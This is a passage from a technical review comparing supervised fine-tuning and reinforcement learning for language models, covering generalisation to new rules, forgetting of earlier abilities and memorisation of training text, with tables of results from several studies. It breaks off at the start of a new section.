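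They then changed the SFT data in two ways. One version used several sets of card values, always stated in the prompt. Another added written reasoning before each answer. The table gives the share of hands solved by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Training rule (Llama / Qwen) | All face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one rule, answers only | 71% / 61% | 0% / 23% | 0% / 6% |
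| SFT, several rules, answers only | 82% / 78% | 64% / 71% | 6% / 7% |
| SFT, one rule, with reasoning | 96% / 95% | 91% / 90% | 86% / 86% |
| SFT, several rules, with reasoning | 97% / 96% | 93% / 93% | 89% / 89% |
| RL after a short round of SFT | 92% / 93% | 87% / 80% | 76% / 80% |

The original test required models both to read a new rule and to calculate with numbers that the training had never used. The table separates these two difficulties. Training on several rules taught the models to read the card values, but they still failed when those values were above 10. Written reasoning helped with both difficulties, even when the training data contained only one rule.

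The results also suggest that the contradiction in the original test prompts was not the main reason SFT failed. Lin and colleagues used a template that stated the same values throughout, and SFT on answers alone still failed.

In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, SFT had similar problems when Lin and colleagues renamed the four moves. Under the new names, both models scored zero after SFT on answers alone, but 95% to 100% after SFT on data with varied names and written reasoning. After RL, the scores were lower, at 55% to 76% for Qwen and 10% to 28% for Llama. However, RL had brought Llama to only 43% under the training conditions, so this was not a strong RL baseline.

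The SFT results depend on earlier RL. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on reasoning that generalises, but not that such reasoning can be obtained without RL. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, so all the figures in the table are somewhat optimistic.

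### Keeping SFT close to the starting model

If SFT fails because it moves the model too far, a penalty on that movement should help. Lin and colleagues tried adding the squared distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$ to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2$$

In Sokoban, a penalty with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised the Llama model's scores from zero to between 48% and 67% when the moves had new names, but lowered its score under the training conditions from 92% to 77%. The trade-off was worse in the card game, where even $\alpha = 0.01$ lowered accuracy under the training rule from 71% to 56% and raised accuracy with all face cards counting as 5 only to 17%. A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model gave mixed results and barely helped in the card game.

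Staying close to the starting model therefore preserves some of its ability to follow new rules, but this explains only part of RL's advantage. RL learned the training task well and kept this ability, while the penalised SFT models that kept more of it learned the task less well. A penalty on distance applies equally to changes in every direction, so it also limits the changes that the task needs.

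Lin and colleagues describe two other ways researchers have modified the loss. One reweights the SFT loss to make its gradient more like RL's, and the other uses PPO's clipping to limit each update. Lin and colleagues did not test either method on the card game.

### Removing the hardest examples

SFT trains a model on every example, but a model trained with GRPO, an RL method, learns nothing from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that this implicit filtering explains why RL generalises better in models that process images.

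To test this, they sampled eight answers to each training example. They called an example easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL models to name objects in photographs and, separately, to locate an object from a description. The tests used drawings and other unusual images, or new kinds of descriptions. The rules did not change, so these tests resemble Chu and colleagues' tests with new card colours and cities.

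SFT on hard examples alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%, but lowered its accuracy on artistic images from 57.3% to 43.3%. SFT on the same number of medium-difficulty examples raised both, to 85.5% and 58.7%. The next table gives the average over four tests with changed images or descriptions, after training on the full dataset or a filtered version.

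| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO, all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT, medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT, easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

(Lu and colleagues list 62.1% for the last entry, but its four component scores average 61.1%.) Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the data in the object-naming task, but they produced much larger gradients than the other examples, which may explain why they did so much damage.

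These runs used LoRA. With full fine-tuning, GRPO remained ahead in one case, where the 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% on artistic images after GRPO, 45.0% after SFT on medium examples and 35.0% after SFT on all examples. Restricting SFT to medium examples therefore removed about two thirds of the gap between SFT and GRPO.

The filter removes unfamiliar answers as well as hard problems, because it counts an example as hard when the model never gave the correct answer in eight attempts. Lu and colleagues present filtering as an alternative to explanations based on the RL objective, but their results fit equally well with the view that SFT does harm when its answers are far from what the model would write. Keeping the hard problems but replacing their answers with more familiar ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

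### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

RL usually trains on several answers to each problem, while SFT datasets often contain one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse than RL whether the answers came from the larger Qwen3 14B or from the RL-trained model, though the RL-trained model's answers gave better results.

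They then increased the number of answers used for SFT. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had found during training, SFT came close to RL. When they added about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match RL's total, SFT did as well as RL. SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3 14B did better than RL.

Surprisingly, wrong answers helped, which Hou and colleagues suggest is because they still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on other tasks.

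Some of the initial gap may be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7% after RL but 1.1% after SFT on answers from Qwen3 14B. Guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model probably often gave answers in a form the grading program didn't recognise.

Hou and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified one-layer network in which each problem has $K$ solution methods. After SFT, the network generalises to problems that need a particular method if at least a fraction $1/\log K$ of the training answers use it, but can fail if that fraction is at most $1/K$. For $K = 100$, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%, although the theorem applies only to large $K$. RL generalises to every method in this setting. But the network starts with no preference among the methods, and RL follows the exact average reward instead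 of an estimate from sampled answers, so it cannot miss a correct method. A real model may never use a rare method during training, in which case RL cannot reinforce it.

### Algorithm or data

The SFT loss does not by itself make a model memorise a rule. Ordinary SFT on suitable answers matched or beat RL in experiments by Lin, Lu, Hou and their colleagues. Chu and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about SFT, although it fits the results from single-rule data and short expert answers.

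The algorithm still matters because it determines which answers the model learns from. In RL, the model generates its own answers and uninformative groups of answers are discarded, while in SFT someone has to choose the data. In both Lin's and Hou's work, the best SFT data came wholly or mostly from models that had already gone through RL. The most plausible conclusion is that RL has a real advantage, which comes largely from the data it produces.

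An experiment on the original card game could test whether training on a model's own text is enough to prevent rule memorisation. Researchers could sample answers from Chu and colleagues' starting model under the training rule, then use the correct ones for SFT. If the model still followed the new rule afterwards, its own text would be enough. If it counted every king as 10, something else in RL would have to explain the difference, such as learning from wrong answers or sampling new answers throughout training.

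## How much each method makes a model forget

Several groups have found that RL causes less forgetting (loss of earlier abilities) than SFT, but they disagree about why. Some newer experiments found considerable forgetting after RL too.

### Matching models on the new task

A model that learns very little of a new task usually keeps its old abilities, so a fair comparison has to match models by how well they learned the task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, and plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on unrelated tests. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, called its Pareto frontier.

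The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for RL and SFT. The SFT answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. Six tests measured abilities the model had before this training, in areas such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming. In a separate experiment, they taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

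As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the old ones hardly changed. The SFT models lost more of their old abilities the better they learned the new task, most sharply in mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated SFT on chemistry with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates, 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL and 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT, so learning rate is less likely to explain the difference here than in many other comparisons.

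Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions (IFEval), answer knowledge questions (MMLU) or play the arithmetic game Countdown. They then measured its average loss on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT answers were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

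| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

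A negative loss is a slight improvement. SFT learned more than GRPO on IFEval, so those rows don't compare the two methods at equal levels of learning. On Countdown, though, GRPO learned far more than SFT and lost nothing.

Some of the SFT losses are so large that they may partly reflect a change in answer format. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. Perhaps it answered every request as if it were an arithmetic puzzle. To look for changes that answer format could not explain, Shenfeld and colleagues compared their models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the representations kept the same arrangement, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

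### One task, many solutions

Shenfeld and colleagues studied the cause in a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network takes a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any even digit if the one pictured is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothes, then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

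Suppose the network is right 80% of the time on a picture of a 6. The table shows two ways it could reach 99%.

| Label | Before | Spread over even labels | Nearly always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 19.8% | 98.2% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, each | 16% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, each | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Forward KL from the start | 0 | 0.43 | 3.11 |

RL rewards all the even labels equally, so in this example it raises their probabilities together and ends near the third column. SFT can end at the last column if the training data labels every even digit 0, as in one version of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. Both networks are equally accurate, but the SFT network has moved much further from its starting point.

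The last row gives the forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against this quantity, measured on the new task, the RL and SFT results fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL divergence accounted for 93%, changes in the network's internal activations for 52% to 55%, and the size of the weight changes for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used.

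They then ran SFT on the closest labels that were always correct. To find these, one deletes the wrong labels from the starting network's predictions and scales up the rest:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,R(y')}$$

In the example, each even label gets 20%. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network had about the same trade-off as RL. In this small setting, then, the extra forgetting from SFT came from the choice of labels, and better labels removed it.

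*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests how SFT may cause forgetting, using a simple classifier in which several labels are equally correct. SFT teaches the classifier an arbitrary preference among them. Because the tasks share weights, learning this preference can also shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks, even if every training label is correct.

### Why RL tends to find a nearby solution

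The same filtering idea helps explain RL. If we sample answers from a model and keep only the right ones, we get the model's distribution with the wrong answers deleted. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that is always right is closer to the model in reverse KL divergence. The distance is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of being right. For the network above, this distance is $\log(1/0.8)$, about 0.22. A policy that always answers 0 would be at a distance of $\log(1/0.16)$, about 1.83.

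An RL step moves the policy towards this filtered distribution, and the next step starts with samples from the new policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the closest perfect policy, but only for a simple class of policies that does not in general include neural networks. The proof also requires each update to move the policy almost all the way to its current target, whereas real RL takes a small step and samples again.

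Small gradient steps favour answers that are already common. In the earlier toy problem, the model gave the right answers A and E 24% and 4% of the time. Filtering out the wrong answers would give A 86% and E 14%, but gradient steps raise A's score faster than E's, so on average RL would end with A above 86%. RL therefore tends towards a solution near the starting model, though not always the nearest one.

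RL also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers, and another group had suggested that this was why it forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by training on chemistry in four ways:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own text | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Text from other models | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, forgot about as little as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the training text rather than on the use of wrong answers. The SimPO result is also evidence against the idea that RL causes little forgetting because its reward carries little information. SimPO's signal is also sparse, with only one comparison per pair of answers, yet it did not protect the model's old abilities.

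Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy text. In their experiments, REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but caused little forgetting, and the largest drop was 7.7 points. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

The relationship is weaker in language models than in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation, and they attribute the rest to measurement noise. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, tasks and methods, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation.

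Some of Chen and colleagues' individual results don't fit the correlation between divergence and forgetting. When they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own correct answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. SFT on the larger model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 but a smaller loss, 11.9 points. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be measurement error. Pooling different tasks may also weaken the correlation, because longer answers can accumulate more divergence.

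*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) independently tested the link between divergence and forgetting, with mixed results. More divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six results, too few to settle the question.

There is a good reason to expect exceptions. Forgetting depends on how the model changes on old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence on the new one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit that uses the old task instead:

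$$\text{change in average reward} \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts, measured on text from the old model. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, accuracy can change by at most ten percentage points.

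A small divergence on the new task gives no similar guarantee. This measure is practical because it needs no data from old tasks, but it works only if changes in behaviour on new prompts come with similar changes on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why this happens. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that on-policy distillation can cause extra forgetting when the teacher is a poor match for the student, but its argument assumes that this relationship is reliable.

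### The model's own answers can go out of date

The experiment with digits suggests that rejection sampling, which is SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, could be an alternative to RL that takes less compute. Those answers come from the policy closest to the starting model among all policies that always answer correctly, so training on them should cause very little forgetting.

Chen and colleagues tried this with five samples per problem, and it did not prevent forgetting. After training on MMLU this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. After training on Countdown, its divergence from the starting model was 797, compared with 71 after GRPO.

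Training a model towards a distribution close to its own evidently does not guarantee that the model stays close to where it started. SFT repeats a few fixed answers per problem, so the model can learn their exact wording instead of the distribution they came from. This risk is smaller when the answer is one of ten labels than when it is a long text. The smaller models' learning rate of 0.0001 was also high for SFT. Lowering it to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the models did not learn the new task as well, even after ten passes over the data.

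Training on fresh answers reduced forgetting much more. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each training pass, then ran SFT on the correct ones. The models matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task and forgot little or no more than with GRPO. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL. The answers therefore need to come from a recent version of the model, but they may not need to be regenerated at every step.

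SFT can also preserve old abilities if developers mix pretraining data into the training set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduced forgetting, even at a high learning rate. Developers who lack the original data can have the model generate similar text and use that instead.

### A simulation with two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy text differently from Shenfeld and colleagues. They picture a model's possible answers as points on a line, with one peak of probability for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT corresponds to minimising the forward KL divergence from the target and RL to minimising the reverse. Researchers usually expect minimising the forward divergence to preserve old knowledge better, because it spreads probability over everything in the target.

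When the simulated model had only one peak, learning the new task made it lose 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak (on a scale from 0 to 1) with SFT and 0.70 with RL. When the model started with two peaks, it lost 0.12 with SFT and almost nothing with RL, because RL could move the second peak and leave the first in place.

In the simulation with two peaks, SFT used a learning rate 15 times as high as RL's, so part of its forgetting may come from its larger updates. At RL's learning rate, SFT failed to learn the new task within 1,000 steps.

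*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a model of this kind whose peaks barely overlap, SFT on new data alone removes the old peak completely. If $\beta$ is the probability on the old peak, the SFT loss on new data is about $-\log(1-\beta)$, which is zero only when $\beta$ is zero.

Real models are less constrained because they can identify the task from the prompt. A model can give new answers to chemistry questions and still give its old answers to programming questions. The simulation shows how on-policy training could protect old knowledge, but it is weak evidence that language models work this way.

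### Changes inside the model

RL probably forgets less for some reason other than its sparse updates, which change few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues observed this sparsity, but it disappeared in 32-bit precision without affecting performance.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) still attributes RL's lower forgetting to sparse updates, and to RL updates for different tasks pointing in nearly unrelated directions. In its experiments, RL changed about 20% of weights by more than 0.00001, while SFT changed 93% by that much. But the SFT updates were about 250 times as large overall, which could explain both why more weights passed that threshold and why the model forgot more.

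Size and learning rate are also hard to separate in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025). Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model, on about 91,000 school mathematics problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Before | GRPO | SFT, one pass | SFT, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35% | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 78% | 73% | 56% |
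| MMLU (knowledge) | 62% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 68% | 47% | 22% | 33% |

Rajani and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces old ones with new. But GRPO training still lowered the model's IFEval score by 21 points, a large drop.

SFT changed the weight matrices roughly 40 to 50 times as much as GRPO. SFT's learning rate was 50 times as high, which alone could produce most of this gap. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but when they tried higher rates for GRPO, training became unstable.

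Both methods made their largest changes to the attention matrices that decide which tokens the model attends to. SFT also made large changes to the MLP layers in the middle of the model, where earlier research had located factual knowledge. Rajani and colleagues suspected that these changes caused the losses on knowledge tests, so they froze those layers and repeated the three passes of SFT. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 25% to 36%, but MMLU fell from 58% to 57% and MMLU-Pro from 18% to 15%. Changes to those layers are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the losses.

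*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks instead at circuits, groups of components that work together on a task. In a Qwen2.5 model trained on science questions, RL preserved more circuits than SFT did, but it also learned the new task more slowly, which may explain some of the preservation.

### When RL forgets too

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made RL look safer than it is by using tasks that may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent visual reasoning tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

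| Training | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

The model had scored 59.5% on the other tests before training, and every method lowered that score. SFT caused the largest drop on average, but not on every test. On RealworldQA, a test with questions about everyday scenes, the score fell from 68.2% to 47.6% after GRPO and to 51.2% after SFT. GRPO also did slightly worse than SFT on POPE, a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture.

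These results fit the distance-based account, since RL has to move the model further when a task is less familiar. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when they placed the new peak further away.

A KL penalty on the new task did not consistently prevent forgetting across model sizes. Luo and colleagues had more success when they penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. This raised GSPO's final average from 55.9% to 67.3%, while protecting an equal number of random weights raised it only to 56.2%.

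RL's advantage can also be very small when the tests resemble the training task. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to use software tools and tested them on other tool-use datasets. GRPO did best in 29 of 54 comparisons and SFT in 19, and GRPO's average lead was less than one point. When developers combine the methods, SFT after RL is especially likely to erase what the model learned from RL, according to *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025). This may be because the SFT updates are much larger.

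### Adapters and forgetting

Small adapters can also limit forgetting, whatever the training method. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model further pretrained on 20 billion tokens of code scored 0.545 on tests of its earlier abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter. After training on programming instructions, the scores were 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter.

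Lower-rank adapters forgot less. In mathematics, rank 256 gave almost no protection against forgetting, scoring 0.567 after instruction training compared with 0.559 for full fine-tuning. The adapters also learned less, which could have been the only reason they forgot less.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) ruled that out by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well. The adapters still generally forgot less, but at high learning rates they could forget more than full fine-tuning. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) gives a possible reason. In its simplified model of attention, forgetting sets in abruptly once a low-rank change becomes large enough, and a low rank does not limit how large the change can be.

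*Least but not Last* (2026) found that forgetting also varied widely depending on which components of the pretrained matrix the adapter started from. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still caused a substantial loss of earlier abilities, and that penalising changes to important weights recovered about four percentage points.

There is less evidence about adapters in RL. Rottman and colleagues found that KL divergence grew with rank under GRPO, which suggests that a low rank should limit forgetting in RL too. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) tested forgetting directly by training robot-control models on a series of tasks. The models forgot little when training combined on-policy RL and LoRA with a large pretrained model. Removing any one of the three led to severe forgetting, so on-policy RL did not prevent it without LoRA.

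## How much training text each method stores

A model can keep all its earlier abilities and still repeat private text from its further training, so verbatim memorisation and forgetting need separate tests. The training data contain prompts and often supplied answers, and RL adds answers that the model writes itself.

The SFT loss covers the supplied answer but usually leaves out the prompt. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) explains that the model is then trained to predict any secret in the answer, but uses a secret in the prompt only to help predict the answer. RL normally leaves out the prompt too and uses the supplied answer only for grading, so the model can store that answer in its weights only if it happens to write it.

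### Finding one answer among 1,000

Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and the model has no idea which. Singling out one number takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Ten yes-or-no questions would be enough if each could halve the range. But an outcome reward only shows whether one particular number is right, so a wrong guess rules out a single candidate. Going through the numbers in order would take about 500 guesses on average and at most 999. The first guess supplies very little information on average:

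$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

GRPO needs about 1,000 guesses on average to find the number, because it does not record which guesses the model has already made, and a group of answers that are all wrong gives no gradient. With eight answers per pass, that is 125 passes over the same problem. The chance of at least one right guess is 0.8% after one pass and 55% after 100.

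A right guess supplies all 10 bits at once, because the update slightly raises the probability of exactly those digits. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65. After each such update, the next right guess tends to come sooner, and enough repetition can store the answer. SFT trains on the right digits in every pass, so it needs far fewer repetitions. The difference shrinks when the model already gives the right answer fairly often. At a success rate of 25%, RL needs only about four attempts to find it.

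### Secrets in the supplied answers

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, compared SFT and GRPO on the same data. With each method, they trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes over 2,000 prompts. Most prompts contained a personnel record and asked for one of its fields. Others asked for a secret that appeared only in the supplied answer, such as a particular user's code.

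Storage was measured by codelength, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Guessing at random among 100 codes gives a codelength of 6.6 bits, so the number of bits the adapter has stored is 6.6 minus the model's codelength.

| Secret | Copies in the training set | Stored by SFT | Stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits (6.6 bits) | 4 | 5.4 bits | 0 |
| Two digits (6.6 bits) | 16 or 64 | Nearly all | 0 |
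| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 1 | 4.5 bits | 0 |
| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 4 | 18.9 bits | 0 |
| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 16 | 23.8 bits | 0 |

GRPO never sampled an eight-digit secret. For each two-digit secret with 64 copies, it sampled 1,536 answers, and at most 10 were right. This is roughly what the starting model's probabilities imply, since an average codelength of 9.1 bits corresponds to a probability of about 0.18%, or about three right answers in 1,536.

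GRPO may have learned something about the two-digit secrets even though the measure gives zero for them, because it counts nothing until the codelength drops below 6.6 bits. The codelength fell by 0.48 bits for the secret that the model guessed ten times, compared with 0.10 bits for secrets it never guessed, so a longer run might have stored some of them. GRPO also used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and a KL penalty, both of which would slow storage.

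An older experiment with a larger model found a similar gap. Pappu, Porter and colleagues studied RL from human feedback in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). In this method, a reward model learns from rated answers and scores the main model's output. They trained Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to complete computer code. They counted an example as memorised if the model's completion differed from the original by at most about 10% of the characters and a control model without that training data did not produce a match.

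The language model memorised 17.6% of the examples when it was fine-tuned on them directly, and 0.9% when they were instead used to train the reward model for RL. For invented file paths containing people's names, the rates were 50% with fine-tuning and 0% with RL. However, the language model's exposure to the examples was not equal, because in RL they could influence it only through the reward model's scores.

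Pappu and colleagues also tested IPO, a preference method similar to DPO. Two Gemma models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the code examples after IPO. Like RL, IPO has a sparse signal, but it trains directly on supplied text. This suggests that the source of the text matters more than the sparsity of the signal. However, the Gemma models memorised only 0.6% of the file paths, which fits this explanation less well.

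After RL, a model can also retain text that it memorised in SFT. Of 319 examples that Gemini Nano-1 had memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after RL on other data. (According to the paper's abstract, most examples remain memorised, but these figures are slightly less than half.) The KL penalty made a larger difference for the file paths. The model reproduced 54.8% of them both before RL and after RL with the strongest penalty, but 12.6% after RL with the weakest.

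### Detecting training examples from the loss

Membership inference means trying to tell whether an item was in the training set, even if the model cannot reproduce it. The usual approach is to check whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the probability that a random training item gets a higher score than a random item from outside the training set. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

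Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, applied this test to Qwen2-7B after either SFT or RLVR, with the same number of passes for each. They trained on 64 problems from MATH-500 and held out 64 others. The AUROC computed from the loss on the reference solutions rose from 0.491 before training to 0.661 after one pass of SFT and 0.908 after two. After two passes of RLVR, it was 0.494.

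That is unsurprising, because RLVR never trains the model on the reference solutions. RLVR raised the loss on these solutions by 0.56 per token for the training problems and by almost the same amount for the held-out ones. The result shows that this detection method fails after RLVR, but not whether RLVR stored other information about the problems.

| Experiment | Model size | How the text entered training | Measure | SFT | RL |
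|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, two-digit secrets | 0.5B | Three passes, 4 to 64 copies | Share of bits stored | 92% | 0% |
| Pappu and colleagues, code | 1.8B | SFT directly, RL through a reward model | Approximate match | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Dai and colleagues, reference solutions | 7B | Two passes, for grading only in RL | AUROC from the loss | 0.908 | 0.494 |

In all three comparisons, RL is better at keeping supplied answers out of the model, but the measures differ too much to show how the gap changes with model size. There seems to be no published experiment that trains copies of a large model on the same problems with SFT and RLVR, then compares how much training text each copy reproduces.

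### Text in the prompts

We expect RL to store little of the prompt because the loss leaves it out. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, tested this by planting a random string of 10 tokens in documents that the model read during RL with PPO or GRPO. They checked whether they could tell from the string's probability which models had trained on the documents. The AUROC was 0.537, with an uncertainty range of 0.412 to 0.658, so the test did no better than chance.

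Pappu and colleagues gave their model the first 50 tokens of a prompt from RL training and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Even after 70 passes with a weak KL penalty, the model approximately reproduced those next 50 tokens for fewer than 0.5% of the prompts.

However, Barbero, Gu and colleagues recovered some RL questions word for word in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). Their method relies on the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Models usually see these markers only in further training. If the input ends with the marker that opens a user's message, the model writes that message itself, often in the style of its training prompts.

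They first applied the method to OLMo 2 13B, whose SFT data are public, and searched for the training example closest to each output. String matching, which required 90% similarity, found almost nothing. They then used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as memorisation. They estimated that string matching had missed at least nine tenths of the memorised data.

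In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question, its correct answer and its explanation but changed the incorrect answer options. The string similarity was 0.70, while the embedding similarity was 0.99. Embedding similarity can detect such cases, but it may also count a new question as memorised when it merely resembles a training question. Rates based on embedding similarity are not comparable with the 17.6% for code.

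Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained from the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B using PPO, an RL algorithm. Some outputs contained an exact training question followed by reasoning and the right answer, though the paper doesn't report how often this happened. During RL, the probability of some training questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, so each takes about 20 fewer bits to encode using the model.

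Barbero and colleagues cannot explain this increase, since PPO does not train the model to predict questions. The model may often repeat the question in its answer, in which case rewarding the answer would also reinforce the question's wording. RL may also have made the model expect a mathematics problem after the template, which would make unseen problems more likely too. The researchers measured only training questions, so the increase could come from either cause. The starting model may also have seen some of these questions in pretraining.

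The successful extraction is consistent with the low rate that Pappu and colleagues found, because searching 100,000 outputs for matches anywhere in the training set can find a few memorised questions even when most prompts are safe.

### Text the model wrote itself

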